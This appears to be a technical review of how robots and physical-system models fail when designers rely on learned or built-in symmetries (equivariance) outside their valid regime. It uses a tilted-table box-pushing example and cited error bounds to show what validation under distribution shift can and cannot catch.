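# Over-trust in learned symmetries in robots and other autonomous systems: how they fail, and what validation and monitoring can catch

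## What a learned symmetry is and what it means to trust one too far

In machine learning, a symmetry is a rule for how the correct output changes, or stays the same, when the input is rotated, reflected or shifted. Engineers of robots, self-driving vehicles and models of physical systems either write such rules into a model or let the model learn them from data. In physical systems, the rules usually hold only approximately and only under some conditions, and a system can fail when its designers rely on a rule outside those conditions.

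A robot arm pushes boxes across a level table towards a marked spot. If the box, the spot and the gripper all turn by 90 degrees about the vertical axis, the correct push turns with them. An engineer who has recorded good pushes towards the north side of the table can therefore rotate them to get good pushes towards the east side, without recording new ones.

If the table tilts by 5 degrees, the rule fails, because gravity pulls the box towards the low edge whichever way the scene faces. To keep the box sliding steadily, the arm must now overcome friction and also account for the part of the box's weight that acts along the slope, which is about 8.7% of the total. If friction is 0.3 of the force pressing the box to the table, a push on the level table takes 30% of the box's weight. On the tilted table, a push uphill takes about 39% and a push downhill about 21%. To move the box straight across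 the slope, the arm must push about 16 degrees uphill of the box's intended path. A controller that only rotates its level-table push would therefore push incorrectly in all three directions.

### The basic terms

A *transformation* g is an operation on a situation x, such as rotating a scene, mirroring a robot's pose or moving a camera. The situation after the transformation is gx. Let f be a function that takes a situation and returns an answer, here a push. *Invariance* means that f(gx) = f(x), so the answer stays the same when the situation is transformed. *Equivariance* means that f(gx) = g f(x), so the answer changes in the matching way. For example, turning the scene and then working out the push gives the same result as working out the push and then turning the push. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the answer.

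The *orbit* of a situation is the set of all situations that the transformations can turn it into. For one layout of box and spot, the orbit under rotation is that layout at every heading. A *symmetry* of the task is a set of transformations under which the true task is invariant or equivariant. Here "true" means that f stands for the push that really works rather than the push that the model outputs, since either can obey the equation when the other does not.

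A robot's action usually consists of several numbers, and g acts on them differently. In *SymVD* (2026), which describes a training method for robot manipulation, the gripper's horizontal movement turns with the workspace, while its change in height, its own rotation and its opening stay the same. So one action can be equivariant in some components and invariant in the rest.

*Equivariance error* is the measured gap between f(gx) and g f(x). *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives about the simplest version, the squared distance ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖² for one situation and one transformation. Measuring the error of a whole function also requires choosing how to combine the errors across situations and transformations. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (Wang, Walters and Yu, 2022) uses the worst case over all of them.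 *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses the spread of the answers on an orbit after each has been turned back to the original frame. The choice matters for a robot because an average can hide a large error at a single heading, which a worst-case measure would reveal.

A model's equivariance error measures whether its outputs are consistent with the symmetry, not whether they are correct. A controller that always outputs zero force has an equivariance error of exactly zero. Domina and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when training a network to predict energies, forces and stresses in groups of atoms. The equivariance error for one component of the stress rose as the network learned, because the untrained network's predictions had been close to zero and so trivially invariant.

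### How a model comes by a symmetry

Engineers want symmetries because a model that has one needs less data. *Morphological symmetries in robot learning* (Ordonez-Apraez, Martin and colleagues) points out that each minute recorded on a robot with four-fold symmetry yields three more minutes of data without further recording. A model with the right symmetry also generalises to headings and mirrored poses that nobody recorded.

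The strictest way to give a network a symmetry is to build it into the architecture. The designer makes the network reuse the same weights for each transformed version of the input, so that every layer, and therefore the whole network, satisfies f(gx) = g f(x). This *built-in symmetry* holds before any training and at every input, although often for fewer transformations than the name suggests. *SymVD* replaces the full circle of rotations with quarter turns to keep the computation manageable, so the guarantee covers only quarter turns. A closely related method, canonicalization, maps each input to a standard pose before the main network processes it.

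The other routes produce a *learned symmetry*, and data augmentation is the most common of them. The engineer adds transformed copies of the training examples, with the answers transformed to match, and trains an ordinary network on the combined set. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) describes a four-legged robot that learned to push objects. When trained without augmentation, the robot typically used only two of its limbs and turned round to use them, whereas with augmentation it used whichever limb was closest.

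Augmentation doesn't force a network to follow the rule, though. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* that training covers a finite number of transformed copies, so the learned symmetry is approximate. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify three-dimensional point clouds. On their synthetic shapes, a few copies per example were enough for rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Transformations that distort angles, such as shears, needed far more copies and still left the network less accurate and less consistent. On a standard set of household objects, combinations of rotation and shift were also harder to learn than either alone. Knowing that a network was trained on augmented data is therefore weak evidence of how well it respects a given transformation.

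A training penalty works more directly. The engineer adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + β × equivariance error

A large weight β pushes the model towards the rule, and a small one lets the data override it. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) proposes a penalty that works with any architecture.

Finally, a method can search for transformations that nobody has specified. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) trains a predictor together with a small set of matrices that generate candidate transformations. The loss rises when a candidate does not fit the data.

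Augmentation assumes that the transformed answer is correct. If the engineer records pushes on the tilted table and rotates them to make more data, most of the new examples have wrong answers, and the network learns them as readily as the right ones. A test set built by the same rotation contains the same wrong answers, so it will not expose the mistake. A penalty that compares predictions with transformed answers, like the one in LieAugmenter, has the same problem when the engineer sets the transformation in advance.

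### Three things that "approximate symmetry" can mean

People use the same phrase for a task that is only nearly symmetric, a model that is only nearly symmetric, and a symmetry that holds in only part of the domain. These cases are easy to confuse, and the remedy for one can be useless for another.

Some tasks are only nearly symmetric. Wang and colleagues give the example of heat spreading through a metal plate, where the heat equation has full rotational symmetry but small variations in the plate's thickness or composition make the symmetry inexact. They call a function ε-approximately equivariant if ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ is at most ε for every transformation g. Real robots are often nearly symmetric too. The Mini-Cheetah, a four-legged robot whose sensor data Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues used, has only approximate left-right symmetry. Even a perfectly symmetric body behaves symmetrically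 only until an outside force breaks the symmetry.

For such tasks, a strict built-in symmetry forces some error, and Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on it. If the true task f has equivariance error ε, and the transformations preserve lengths as rotations do, then a strictly equivariant model h errs by at least ε/2 somewhere. Since h(gx) and g h(x) are the same point, the gap between f(gx) and g f(x) cannot exceed the model's error at gx plus its error at x. One of those two errors must therefore be at least half the gap.

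On the tilted table, the task's equivariance error is greatest when the scene rotates by 180 degrees, which turns an uphill push into a downhill one. The error is then about 17.4% of the box's weight, so by the bound, a strictly equivariant controller must be wrong by at least half that, 8.7% of the weight, for some push. The level-table rule is wrong by about that much for pushes in every direction. Because the architecture excludes the right answer, more data cannot help unless the designer also gives the controller the slope's direction as an input that rotates with the scene.

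A model may be only nearly symmetric because it learned the symmetry imperfectly, even if the task is perfectly symmetric. Domina and colleagues call learned equivariance "inherently approximate" and compare its error with the model's total error on test structures. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses, so asymmetry was a small part of the energy error and a more noticeable part of the force error. More augmentation or a heavier penalty is a sensible response here, but would make matters worse on the tilted table.

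A symmetry can also hold in only part of the domain. The table might be level on one half and sloped on the other, or a wall might block the arm on one side. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) lists common causes of broken symmetry in robot control: hidden objects, uneven surroundings, complex dynamics, and kinematic singularities, which are poses where an arm loses a direction of motion.

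A symmetry may also hold for only some transformations. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2023) calls a symmetry approximate when the error stays small for every transformation, and partial when it stays small only for some. On the table with the 5-degree tilt, suppose that an error of 2% of the box's weight is tolerable. Rotations of the scene up to about 13 degrees are then within tolerance. A 10-degree rotation passes, but two in a row do not, because they add up to 20 degrees. The paper notes that the transformations within a nonzero tolerance usually do not form a group (a set closed under combination), so checking small rotations does not show that larger ones built from them are also within tolerance.

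### Valid regime and over-trust

The *valid regime* of a symmetry is the set of situations and transformations for which the symmetry holds for the task within a stated tolerance. The term means little without that tolerance. For the box-pusher, if the tolerance is 2% of the box's weight and the symmetry covers rotations through the full circle, the table has to be level to within about 0.6 degrees.

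Some robotics papers state the conditions under which their symmetry holds. *Hierarchical Equivariant Policy via Frame Transfer* (2025) builds in shifts and rotations about the vertical axis but leaves out rotations that tip the scene, since gravity often makes those invalid. *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), about a controller that uses both a camera and a touch sensor, claims symmetry only for rotations that turn the robot, the objects and the sensors together while the background and lighting stay fixed. The tilted table breaks this kind of condition because the objects turned but the slope did not.

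*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. An *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) in which the maker intends the system to operate. The boundaries these terms describe need not match those of the valid regime. New colours on the boxes are a distribution shift, but they don't change the physics of pushing. A design domain of "indoor work on tables sloping up to 5 degrees" includes many tables on which the rotation rule is false. A camera bolted to the table returns the same picture whether or not the table is level, so the arm can leave the valid regime with no change in its visual input.

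*Over-trust* is a designer's reliance on a symmetry for situations or transformations where nobody has shown that it holds. The idea draws on research into how people use automation, where *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines misuse as the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. For the box-pusher, the critical assumption is that the table is level. A designer over-trusts the symmetry by testing pushes in one direction on a level bench, relying on the symmetry for the other directions, and shipping the arm to a site where nobody has measured the tables. This is over-trust even if every table there turns out to be level.

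Over-trust is defined by the evidence for a symmetry rather than by the outcome, so a system can over-trust a symmetry without failing. Relying on a doubtful symmetry sometimes even improves performance. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports simulated arm tasks that had rotational symmetry but were viewed by a camera at an angle, so rotating the image did not match rotating the scene. The network with the built-in rotation rule still outperformed the alternatives. That result is a reason to try such a network on other tasks, but it still needs to be tested on each one.

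Over-trust in this sense also differs from an operator's complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to other tasks competing for the operator's attention, whereas over-trust here is a designer's error that is in the system before an operator starts monitoring it.

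## Where a symmetry is true, where it is false and where it is untested

A symmetry can hold for some situations and transformations and fail for others, so it helps to look at pairs of one situation x and one transformation g. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sorts these pairs by whether the transformed situation gx occurs in the data and, if it does, whether the symmetry gives the right answer there.

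### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Let f be the true task and p(x) the probability density of situation x, which is zero for situations that never occur. For a model that obeys the symmetry, and for a situation x that does occur, there are three possibilities:

- *Correct equivariance*: gx also occurs, and f(gx) = g f(x).
- *Incorrect equivariance*: gx also occurs, but f(gx) ≠ g f(x).
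- *Extrinsic equivariance*: gx never occurs, so p(gx) = 0.

Pairs in which x itself never occurs go into a separate "undefined" set.

The paper's example is a digit-reading network that gives the same answer when an image is rotated 180 degrees. A 0 is still a 0 after the rotation, so the equivariance is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so the equivariance is incorrect and the network must misread one of them. A 4 becomes an upside-down 4, which does not appear in a set of upright digits, so the equivariance is extrinsic. The network will still label the upside-down image a 4, but the data contain no example to check that label against.

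The type of symmetry depends on both the digit and the transformation. A handwritten 4 can resemble a 7 after a quarter turn and a flip, so for the same 4, the symmetry is extrinsic under one transformation and incorrect under another. When Wang and colleagues built all the quarter turns and flips into a network, its accuracy on handwritten 4s was 95.5%, compared with 98.1% for an ordinary network.

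If the box-pushing robot's table is level and the arm pushes in every direction, all the rotations are correct. If the table tilts by 5 degrees and the arm pushes both uphill and downhill, the half turn is incorrect. If the table has the same tilt but the target is always at the low edge, the arm only pushes downhill. The half turn is then extrinsic, because it produces an uphill push that never occurs. The physics is the same in both tilted cases, and only the data differ.

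*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, the 2022 paper that introduced the three types, treats the true answer at gx as undefined when gx never occurs. This is reasonable for an upside-down 4, but the robot's uphill push has a definite right answer that nobody has measured. For physical systems, "extrinsic" is therefore best read as "untested". An extrinsic pair may lie inside or outside the valid regime, and a designer who relies on one without further evidence is over-trusting the symmetry.

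### The least error that a false symmetry forces

A model with a built-in symmetry cannot fit both sides of an incorrect pair, and Wang and colleagues calculate the smallest error it can achieve. An invariant classifier gives every situation in an orbit the same label, so it will be wrong wherever the true label is different. Its best choice is the label that covers the most probability, which the paper calls the majority label. The probability left over is the orbit's *total dissent*:

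k(Gx) = the smallest value, over all labels y, of the probability that a situation lies in the orbit Gx and has a true label other than y

The orbits do not overlap, so their errors add up:

classification error ≥ the sum of k(Gx) over all orbits

For continuous transformations, the sum becomes an integral. A flexible enough invariant classifier can reach this bound by choosing the majority label everywhere.

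The paper gives an example with four situations and one transformation that swaps them in pairs, called orbits. One orbit contains x₀ and x₁, which have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and different labels. A classifier with the symmetry must give both the same label. Its error is lowest if it uses the label of x₁, which makes it wrong whenever x₀ occurs, so this orbit contributes 0.3 to the total dissent. The other orbit, x₂ and x₃, has the remaining 0.3 of the probability and contributes no dissent. The classifier's error is therefore at least 0.3, whereas a classifier without the symmetry could label all four situations correctly.

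In a simulated test of the predicted limits, a robot arm had either to stack two blocks or to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. When the scene is mirrored, the correct stacking action is mirrored too, but mirroring the sorting action sends each object to the wrong side. If c is the share of stacking tasks, a mirror-equivariant controller can achieve a success rate of at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The trained equivariant controller followed that bound closely as c changed, while an ordinary network's success rate stayed roughly constant.

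The bound depends on accurate information about which pairs are false. For printed digits, Wang and colleagues assumed that a 6 and a 9 are exact half turns of each other and calculated a minimum error of 10%. The trained network's error was 7.5%, below that minimum. They suggest this happened because a turned 9 looks slightly different from a 6 in some fonts. The network still classified only 63% of the 6s correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary network.

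When the model predicts a number instead of a label, variance plays the part of dissent. An invariant model gives one number for the whole orbit. The number with the smallest mean squared error is the average of the true answers, and the error that remains is their variance:

mean squared error ≥ the sum over orbits of (probability of the orbit) × (variance of f on the orbit)

For an equivariant model, calculating the theoretical minimum error starts with transforming each true answer back to a common frame. If the transformations preserve lengths, the minimum is the variance of the transformed answers. In tests on randomly generated functions, the trained networks' errors were within 0.2% of this minimum.

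### The tilted table

Suppose the robot shoves the box and releases it at 0.5 m/s, and a model has to predict how far the box will slide. The friction coefficient is still 0.3 and the tilt is still 5 degrees, so gravity adds to friction if the box slides uphill and partly offsets it if the box slides downhill. The distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

| Push | Deceleration | Sliding distance |
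|---|---|---|
| Level table | 9.81 × 0.3 = 2.94 m/s² | 4.2 cm |
| Downhill | 9.81 × (0.3 cos 5° − sin 5°) = 2.08 m/s² | 6.0 cm |
| Uphill | 9.81 × (0.3 cos 5° + sin 5°) = 3.79 m/s² | 3.3 cm |

On a level table, turning a push by 180 degrees doesn't change how far the object slides. A predictor with this symmetry built in must predict the same distance for uphill and downhill pushes on a tilted table. If the data contain both equally often, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average distance, about 4.7 cm. It is wrong by about 1.4 cm each way, for a mean squared error of about 1.85 cm². Predicting the level-table distance of 4.2 cm is slightly worse, at about 2.0 cm², because the tilt lengthens the downhill slide more than it shortens the uphill one.

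This bound is an average, so it depends on how often each push occurs. If only one push in ten goes uphill, the best single answer rises to about 5.7 cm and the mean squared error falls to about 0.67 cm², but the error on uphill pushes grows from 1.4 cm to 2.4 cm. The lower average would mislead a designer who needs every push to land within 2 cm.

A false symmetry can also distort a model's confidence. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin et al., 2025) extends the error bounds to calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In its experiments, calibration was worse when the model's symmetry did not match the data's. The paper also studies whether such a model reports error from its own limitations as randomness in the data. For example, a direction-blind predictor that also estimated its uncertainty might report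 a scatter of about 1.4 cm, as if the box moved randomly, although the direction of the push determines the distance exactly.

### How a change in conditions creates risk

Both Wang and colleagues and Berman and colleagues assume there is no distribution shift. Under that assumption, an extrinsic pair adds nothing to the minimum error, because the transformed input gx never occurs. The assumption may not hold for a deployed robot.

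Even a change in how often familiar situations occur can raise a trained classifier's error. In the four-situation example, suppose the probabilities of x₀ and x₁ swap after training. The minimum error is still 0.3, but the trained classifier keeps using the old majority label, so its error rises to 0.4.

New situations are a greater concern, because the training data may contain no warning about them. The argument that distribution shift will expose a false symmetry has four premises:

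1. The model follows the symmetry at gx even though gx was not in its data. A built-in symmetry guarantees this, whereas a learned one may or may not extend that far.
2. The original data do not show whether the model's answer at gx is right.
3. In use, gx begins to occur.
4. For some of these new situations, the symmetry is false.

Suppose that every recorded push goes north, which on this table is downhill. The box slides 6.0 cm each time, so the direction-blind predictor learns to output 6.0 cm and passes every test on northward pushes. Northward pushes would also move the box 6.0 cm on a level, more slippery table with a friction coefficient of 0.21. A southward push would move it 6.0 cm on the level table but 3.3 cm on the tilted one. The designer cannot tell from the recorded distances which table the robot has, but could find out with a spirit level or a single southward push.

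If the customer then moves the target to the south side of the tilted table, each prediction is 2.7 cm too long. If half the pushes go south, the mean squared error is about 3.7 cm². That is twice the minimum for a predictor that ignores direction on the new mix of pushes, because the model was fitted to the old mix. A robot that plans its next push from the predicted position can carry the error into later pushes.

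The third and fourth premises may be false, in which case the untested symmetry does no harm. But gx can occur even when conditions have not changed. If 1,000 recorded pushes include none that go uphill, uphill pushes could still make up to about 0.3% of the robot's normal work, at the 95% confidence level.

The designer of an equivariant network has to record which directions the training data covered, because inspecting the trained network will not reveal them. *To Augment or Not to Augment* (2025) proves that when gradient descent, the standard training method, trains such a network with a loss that the symmetry leaves unchanged, the orientation of each training example does not affect the result. A network trained only on northward pushes is therefore the same as one also trained on rotated copies of them. A statistical test of the data's symmetry can show that southward pushes are missing,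 but not how far an object pushed south would slide.

The model's confidence also doesn't show where the symmetry is untested. An invariant predictor assigns the same uncertainty to all situations related by the symmetry. If it is trained only on northward pushes, and the object slides 6.0 cm each time, it can become very confident about those pushes and will be just as confident about southward ones.

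Some theoretical guarantees assume that the problem does not arise. Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees*, prove learning guarantees for a method that predicts quantities such as the contact forces on a robot, together with their uncertainty. They assume that the distribution of inputs is invariant, meaning that each transformed situation is as likely as the original. This rules out extrinsic pairs, in which one situation occurs and its transformed version never does. Data from a robot that has only pushed north do not satisfy the assumption, so its designer cannot use the guarantee for southward pushes.

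### Whether a mismatched symmetry can help

Researchers have found both benefits and harms from extrinsic symmetry. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* argues for the benefits. In one experiment, a network had to work out which of eight rotations connected two images of three coloured ducks. The researchers distorted the images, for instance by tilting the camera, so that rotating an image no longer matched rotating the ducks. As long as the rotated images fell outside the data distribution, the equivariant network beat an ordinary one, especially when there were few training examples. Adding rotated images to the ordinary network's training data helped it nearly as much, so the benefit was not specific to built-in symmetry.

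When the symmetry was false, the result reversed and the ordinary network did better. The researchers changed the task so that the right answer switched to the opposite rotation whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. A zero rotation and a half turn are each their own opposite, so a quarter of the cases were unaffected. In the other three quarters, each orbit was split evenly between two answers. The best possible accuracy for the network that assumed the symmetry was therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and its accuracy after training matched that limit.

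In simulated robot tasks, the benefit of imposing a symmetry also depended on how closely it resembled the real one. As the researchers lowered the camera from directly overhead to 15 degrees above the table, the equivariant controller's performance fell, with the sharpest drop between 30 and 15 degrees. The ordinary controller's performance mostly stayed the same, but it improved at pulling and pushing blocks. The researchers suggest this is because a lower camera makes the gripper's height easier to see.

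In the 2023 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, Wang and colleagues prove that an extrinsic symmetry can also do harm. Their example has four points in three-dimensional space. Points with one label lie above a horizontal plane and points with the other label lie below it, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. Reflection in the plane is an extrinsic symmetry here because none of the reflected points occur in the data. If the designer makes the classifier invariant to that reflection, it can no longer use height. Seen from above, the points sit at the corners of a square, with matching labels on opposite corners. No straight line separates the two labels, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

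They found the same effect in a simulated robot that sorted objects to the left and right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey, so a mirrored workspace never occurred. A mirror-equivariant controller succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary one. The equivariant controller had to learn to tell left from right by the shades of grey, whereas the ordinary controller could do so directly.

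These findings are compatible. An extrinsic symmetry does not raise the minimum error of a model with unlimited flexibility. But real models have limited flexibility and data, and the symmetry can harm them by removing the easiest clue to the right answer. It seems to help when it is close to a real symmetry and so steers the network towards useful features. That is an interpretation, and Wang and colleagues leave the question of when extrinsic symmetry helps or harms to future work.

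A more important limitation for over-trust is that these experiments scored the models on the kinds of situation they had trained on. A better score means that the symmetry helped in a familiar situation x, but it is not evidence that the model's answer is right in the transformed situation gx.

*Certified World Models* (2026) trained models of a simple simulated system on a wedge of directions and tested them on the full circle. When the system's rotational symmetry was exact, the equivariant model was 68 to 320 times better outside the wedge than a model without the symmetry. The experiment then gradually broke the symmetry by strengthening the forces along one axis, and the equivariant model's error rose smoothly with the asymmetry. It became worse than the other model once the measured asymmetry passed a threshold between about 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the random seed. An untested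 symmetry can therefore help a model greatly or harm it outside the training data, depending on how nearly true the symmetry is there.

### How much symmetry to impose

Petrache and Trivedi treat how much symmetry to impose on a model as a trade-off between two kinds of error. *Generalisation error* is the gap between a model's performance on its training examples and on new examples from the same distribution. *Approximation error* is the smallest error that any model of the chosen type can reach. Imposing more symmetry lowers their bound on generalisation error, because the model has fewer distinct situations to learn, but raises their bound on approximation error, because the model has less freedom to fit the task.

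Let λ be the share of the transformations that the model respects exactly, n the number of training examples and d a measure of the dimension of the set of transformations. When nλ is large enough, their bound on the total error has this form:

a term that does not depend on λ + C² λ^(2/d) + C₁ / √(nλ)

The middle term grows with λ and the last one shrinks, so a single value of λ is best. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this value is proportional to n^(−d/(d+4)), capped at 1. According to the bound, the more data a designer has, the less symmetry the model should impose.

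Petrache and Trivedi take their result to confirm the intuition that a model's symmetry should match the data's. The formula supports this only loosely, because it is an upper bound, and the value of λ that minimizes the bound need not minimize the actual error. The constant C also depends on how sharply the right answer can change between situations, not on how symmetric the task is. An earlier step in their proof does account for the task's symmetry, and there the approximation error is zero when the task is exactly symmetric. They say they do not expect the best value of λ to be sharp at this level of generality. A robot designer cannot use the formula to decide how many rotations to build in.

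*How far can symmetry help* (2026) gives an exact version of the trade-off for a narrower statistical problem, estimating covariance, which describes how measurements at different times vary together. When a method forces the estimate to be symmetric, the squared error splits into two parts. One comes from the limited sample and falls as the imposed symmetry increases. The other is the squared size of the real asymmetry the method has removed, and it does not depend on the sample. In simulations with up to 6,300 samples, *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) found that the amount of asymmetry a statistician can safely ignore shrinks as the data improve. *Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2024) derives a similar split for neural networks and concludes that imposing more symmetry than the data have can improve or worsen performance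 on new data.

In the tilted-table example, suppose the robot's camera measures each slide with a random error of typically 4 cm, and the designer records the same number of pushes uphill and downhill. The designer can average each direction separately or pool all the pushes into one average. Pooling halves the squared error due to noise but adds a fixed 1.85 cm² due to the tilt.

| Pushes in each direction | Squared error, separate averages | Squared error, pooled average |
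|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 cm² | 9.8 cm² |
| 4 | 4.0 cm² | 3.8 cm² |
| 5 | 3.2 cm² | 3.4 cm² |
| 100 | 0.16 cm² | 1.9 cm² |

Assuming the false symmetry makes predictions more accurate with up to four pushes in each direction, but less accurate with five or more. By 100, nearly all the error in predictions that assume the symmetry comes from the tilt. A designer who adopted the symmetry because it helped in a small pilot would need to check it again after collecting more data, even if the table had not moved.

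## Whether a learned symmetry holds outside the training data

A designer who relies on a learned symmetry outside the training data assumes both that the model still follows the symmetry there and that the symmetry is still true there. Building a symmetry into the model guarantees the first assumption, but learning it from data guarantees neither. Most experiments test only the first, because researchers choose tasks whose true symmetry they already know.

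### How LieAugmenter searches for a symmetry

LieAugmenter, the discovery method by Santos-Escriche and colleagues, learns transformations as *generators*, small matrices that each describe a direction of change. The matrix exponential turns a generator L into a transformation, g = exp(wL), where the number w sets the size of the change. For rotations in a plane, L has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and w is the angle in radians.

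For each training example, with input x and recorded answer y, the method does the following:

1. It draws several random amounts w, ten in most of the experiments, and computes a transformation g from each.
2. It applies each g to the input and to the answer, which gives gx and gy.
3. It compares the network's prediction at gx with gy, and its prediction at x with y.
4. It adjusts the network and the generators together to shrink both gaps.

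A candidate that scrambles the answers keeps the loss high, so training moves the generator elsewhere.

A transformation that changes nothing would keep the loss low, so Santos-Escriche and colleagues penalise transformed copies that look too much like their originals, and they fix the size of each generator. The method therefore returns some transformation whether or not the task has a symmetry. It also cannot return a reflection, because no sequence of small continuous changes of this kind ends in a mirror image, so it would miss the left-right symmetry of a legged robot.

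Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, every transformation the method learns is a true symmetry of the task. One condition is that the ordinary training data single out the true function among all the functions the network could represent. A flexible network trained on narrow data does not meet this condition. Suppose that all the recorded pushes on the tilted table point within 10 degrees of downhill, and that the box slides within 0.1 cm of 6.0 cm each time. LieAugmenter could rotate these examples into uphill pushes that are also labelled 6.0 cm, although the true uphill distance is 3.3 cm. The network could learn these false examples easily, because no recorded uphill push contradicts them.

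Data from a wider range of headings test the rule better, because small rotations then map some recorded pushes onto others, and any disagreement raises the loss. Larger rotations may still take pushes outside the data, where the method extends the rule by combining small rotations. This works if the symmetry is exact, but if it is only approximate, the errors can add up, as they did when two acceptable 10-degree rotations of the tilted table combined into an unacceptable 20-degree rotation.

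### What the bound on risk requires

Proposition 5.4 of the LieAugmenter paper concerns a model that meets transformed data. Let R be the model's average loss on the original data, and R_g its average loss after the transformation g has acted on every input and every answer. Then

R_g ≤ R + c × (average of ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖)

where c is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the prediction. The quantity in brackets is the model's equivariance error for that transformation.

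The proof replaces the prediction f(gx) with g f(x), which changes the loss by at most c times the gap between them. If transforming both the prediction and the answer leaves the loss unchanged, the loss of g f(x) against gy equals the loss of f(x) against y. For an exactly equivariant model the gap is zero, so R_g = R.

The result is correct, but a robot designer has to check each of its premises. The first is that the new data must be the old data moved by g, with the same mix of layouts, speeds and objects. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also give a version that averages over random transformations. This version covers a mixture of headings, but the average can hide poor performance at one heading.

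The answers must also move with the inputs. The proposition does not establish this; it is part of the definition of the transformed data. When the loss is ordinary distance and g preserves lengths, the triangle inequality shows what happens without it. Writing t(x) for the true answer,

‖f(gx) − t(gx)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − t(x)‖ + ‖g t(x) − t(gx)‖

The terms on the right are the model's inconsistency, its ordinary error, and how far the task departs from the symmetry. A designer can estimate the first two from existing data, but the third requires a measurement at gx. For the direction-blind predictor trained only on downhill pushes, the first two terms are zero, so the third accounts for the whole 2.7 cm error on uphill pushes.

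The loss also has to be unchanged by the symmetry, as ordinary distance is under rotation. A loss that penalizes an overshoot towards the table's edge more than one towards the middle fails this requirement, because a rotation can turn one kind of overshoot into the other.

Changes in friction, payload and tilt do not meet these premises automatically:

- **Friction.** If wear lowers the friction coefficient of the level table from 0.3 to 0.2, the slide lengthens from 4.2 cm to 6.4 cm. No rotation connects the two cases, because the scene looks the same and only the answer differs. An engineer could make friction an input and add a scaling rule, since halving the friction on a level table doubles the distance. On the tilted table that rule fails as well: halving the friction more than triples the downhill slide.
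- **Payload.** A heavier box released at the same speed slides equally far, because friction and inertia grow in proportion, but it takes a harder push to move. Ignoring payload is therefore right for a model that predicts sliding distance and wrong for one that outputs forces.
- **Tilt.** The inputs can rotate exactly as before while the answers do not, which breaks the second premise.

### The rotated-digit test

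Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested the method by training small image networks on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees either way from upright, then testing them on the remaining angles. For comparison, they also trained and tested networks on digits at all angles.

One network trained on copies rotated through the full circle. The paper calls this oracle augmentation because the researchers supplied the true symmetry. Two others used older discovery methods, *LieGAN* and *Augerino+*. *LieGAN* finds transformations that keep the distribution of inputs the same, without using the answers, and a second network then trains on the transformed copies. *Augerino+* adjusts its transformations using only the prediction loss. The figures are averages over three training runs.

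| Method | Accuracy, full circle | Accuracy, unseen angles | Equivariance error, unseen angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.17% | 55.24% | 7.19 |
| Built-in quarter turns | 96.78% | 55.60% | 5.78 |
| Augerino+ | 96.85% | 57.68% | 3.97 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.08% | 90.82% | 3.26 |
| LieGAN | 98.69% | 91.59% | 5.82 |
| Oracle augmentation | 99.06% | 99.09% | 3.87 |

On the full circle, the best and worst methods differ by less than three percentage points. On unseen angles they differ by about 44 points, so the full-circle results were almost no help in predicting the larger gap.

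Augerino+ was nearly as consistent as the oracle-trained network but made more than forty times as many mistakes. The equivariance error compares the scores a network gives to rotated images and does not measure whether the highest score goes to the right digit. This version also averages over angles before taking the difference, so opposite errors can cancel. A second version without that flaw still gives similar values, 5.26 for Augerino+ and 4.75 for the oracle.

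Proposition 5.4 also can't separate good networks from bad ones here. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, computed on a network's raw scores, c can be 1, so the bound adds the whole equivariance error to the ordinary loss. With errors of this size, the bound for every network in the table is higher than the loss from guessing at random among ten digits, which is about 2.3. It therefore doesn't rule out worse-than-random performance for any of them.

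In Santos-Escriche and colleagues' table, LieAugmenter scores eight points below oracle augmentation on the unseen angles, with about ten times as many errors, although they write that it "matches oracle augmentation" there. They attribute part of LieAugmenter's loss of accuracy at these angles to confusion between 6s and 9s, but the same ambiguity affects the oracle-trained network, which still reaches 99%. They also suggest that longer training might help. The ranking of LieAugmenter and LieGAN is uncertain too. LieAugmenter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the three runs. When the researchers stopped averaging predictions over transformed copies at test time, LieAugmenter scored 93.40% and LieGAN 84.97%.

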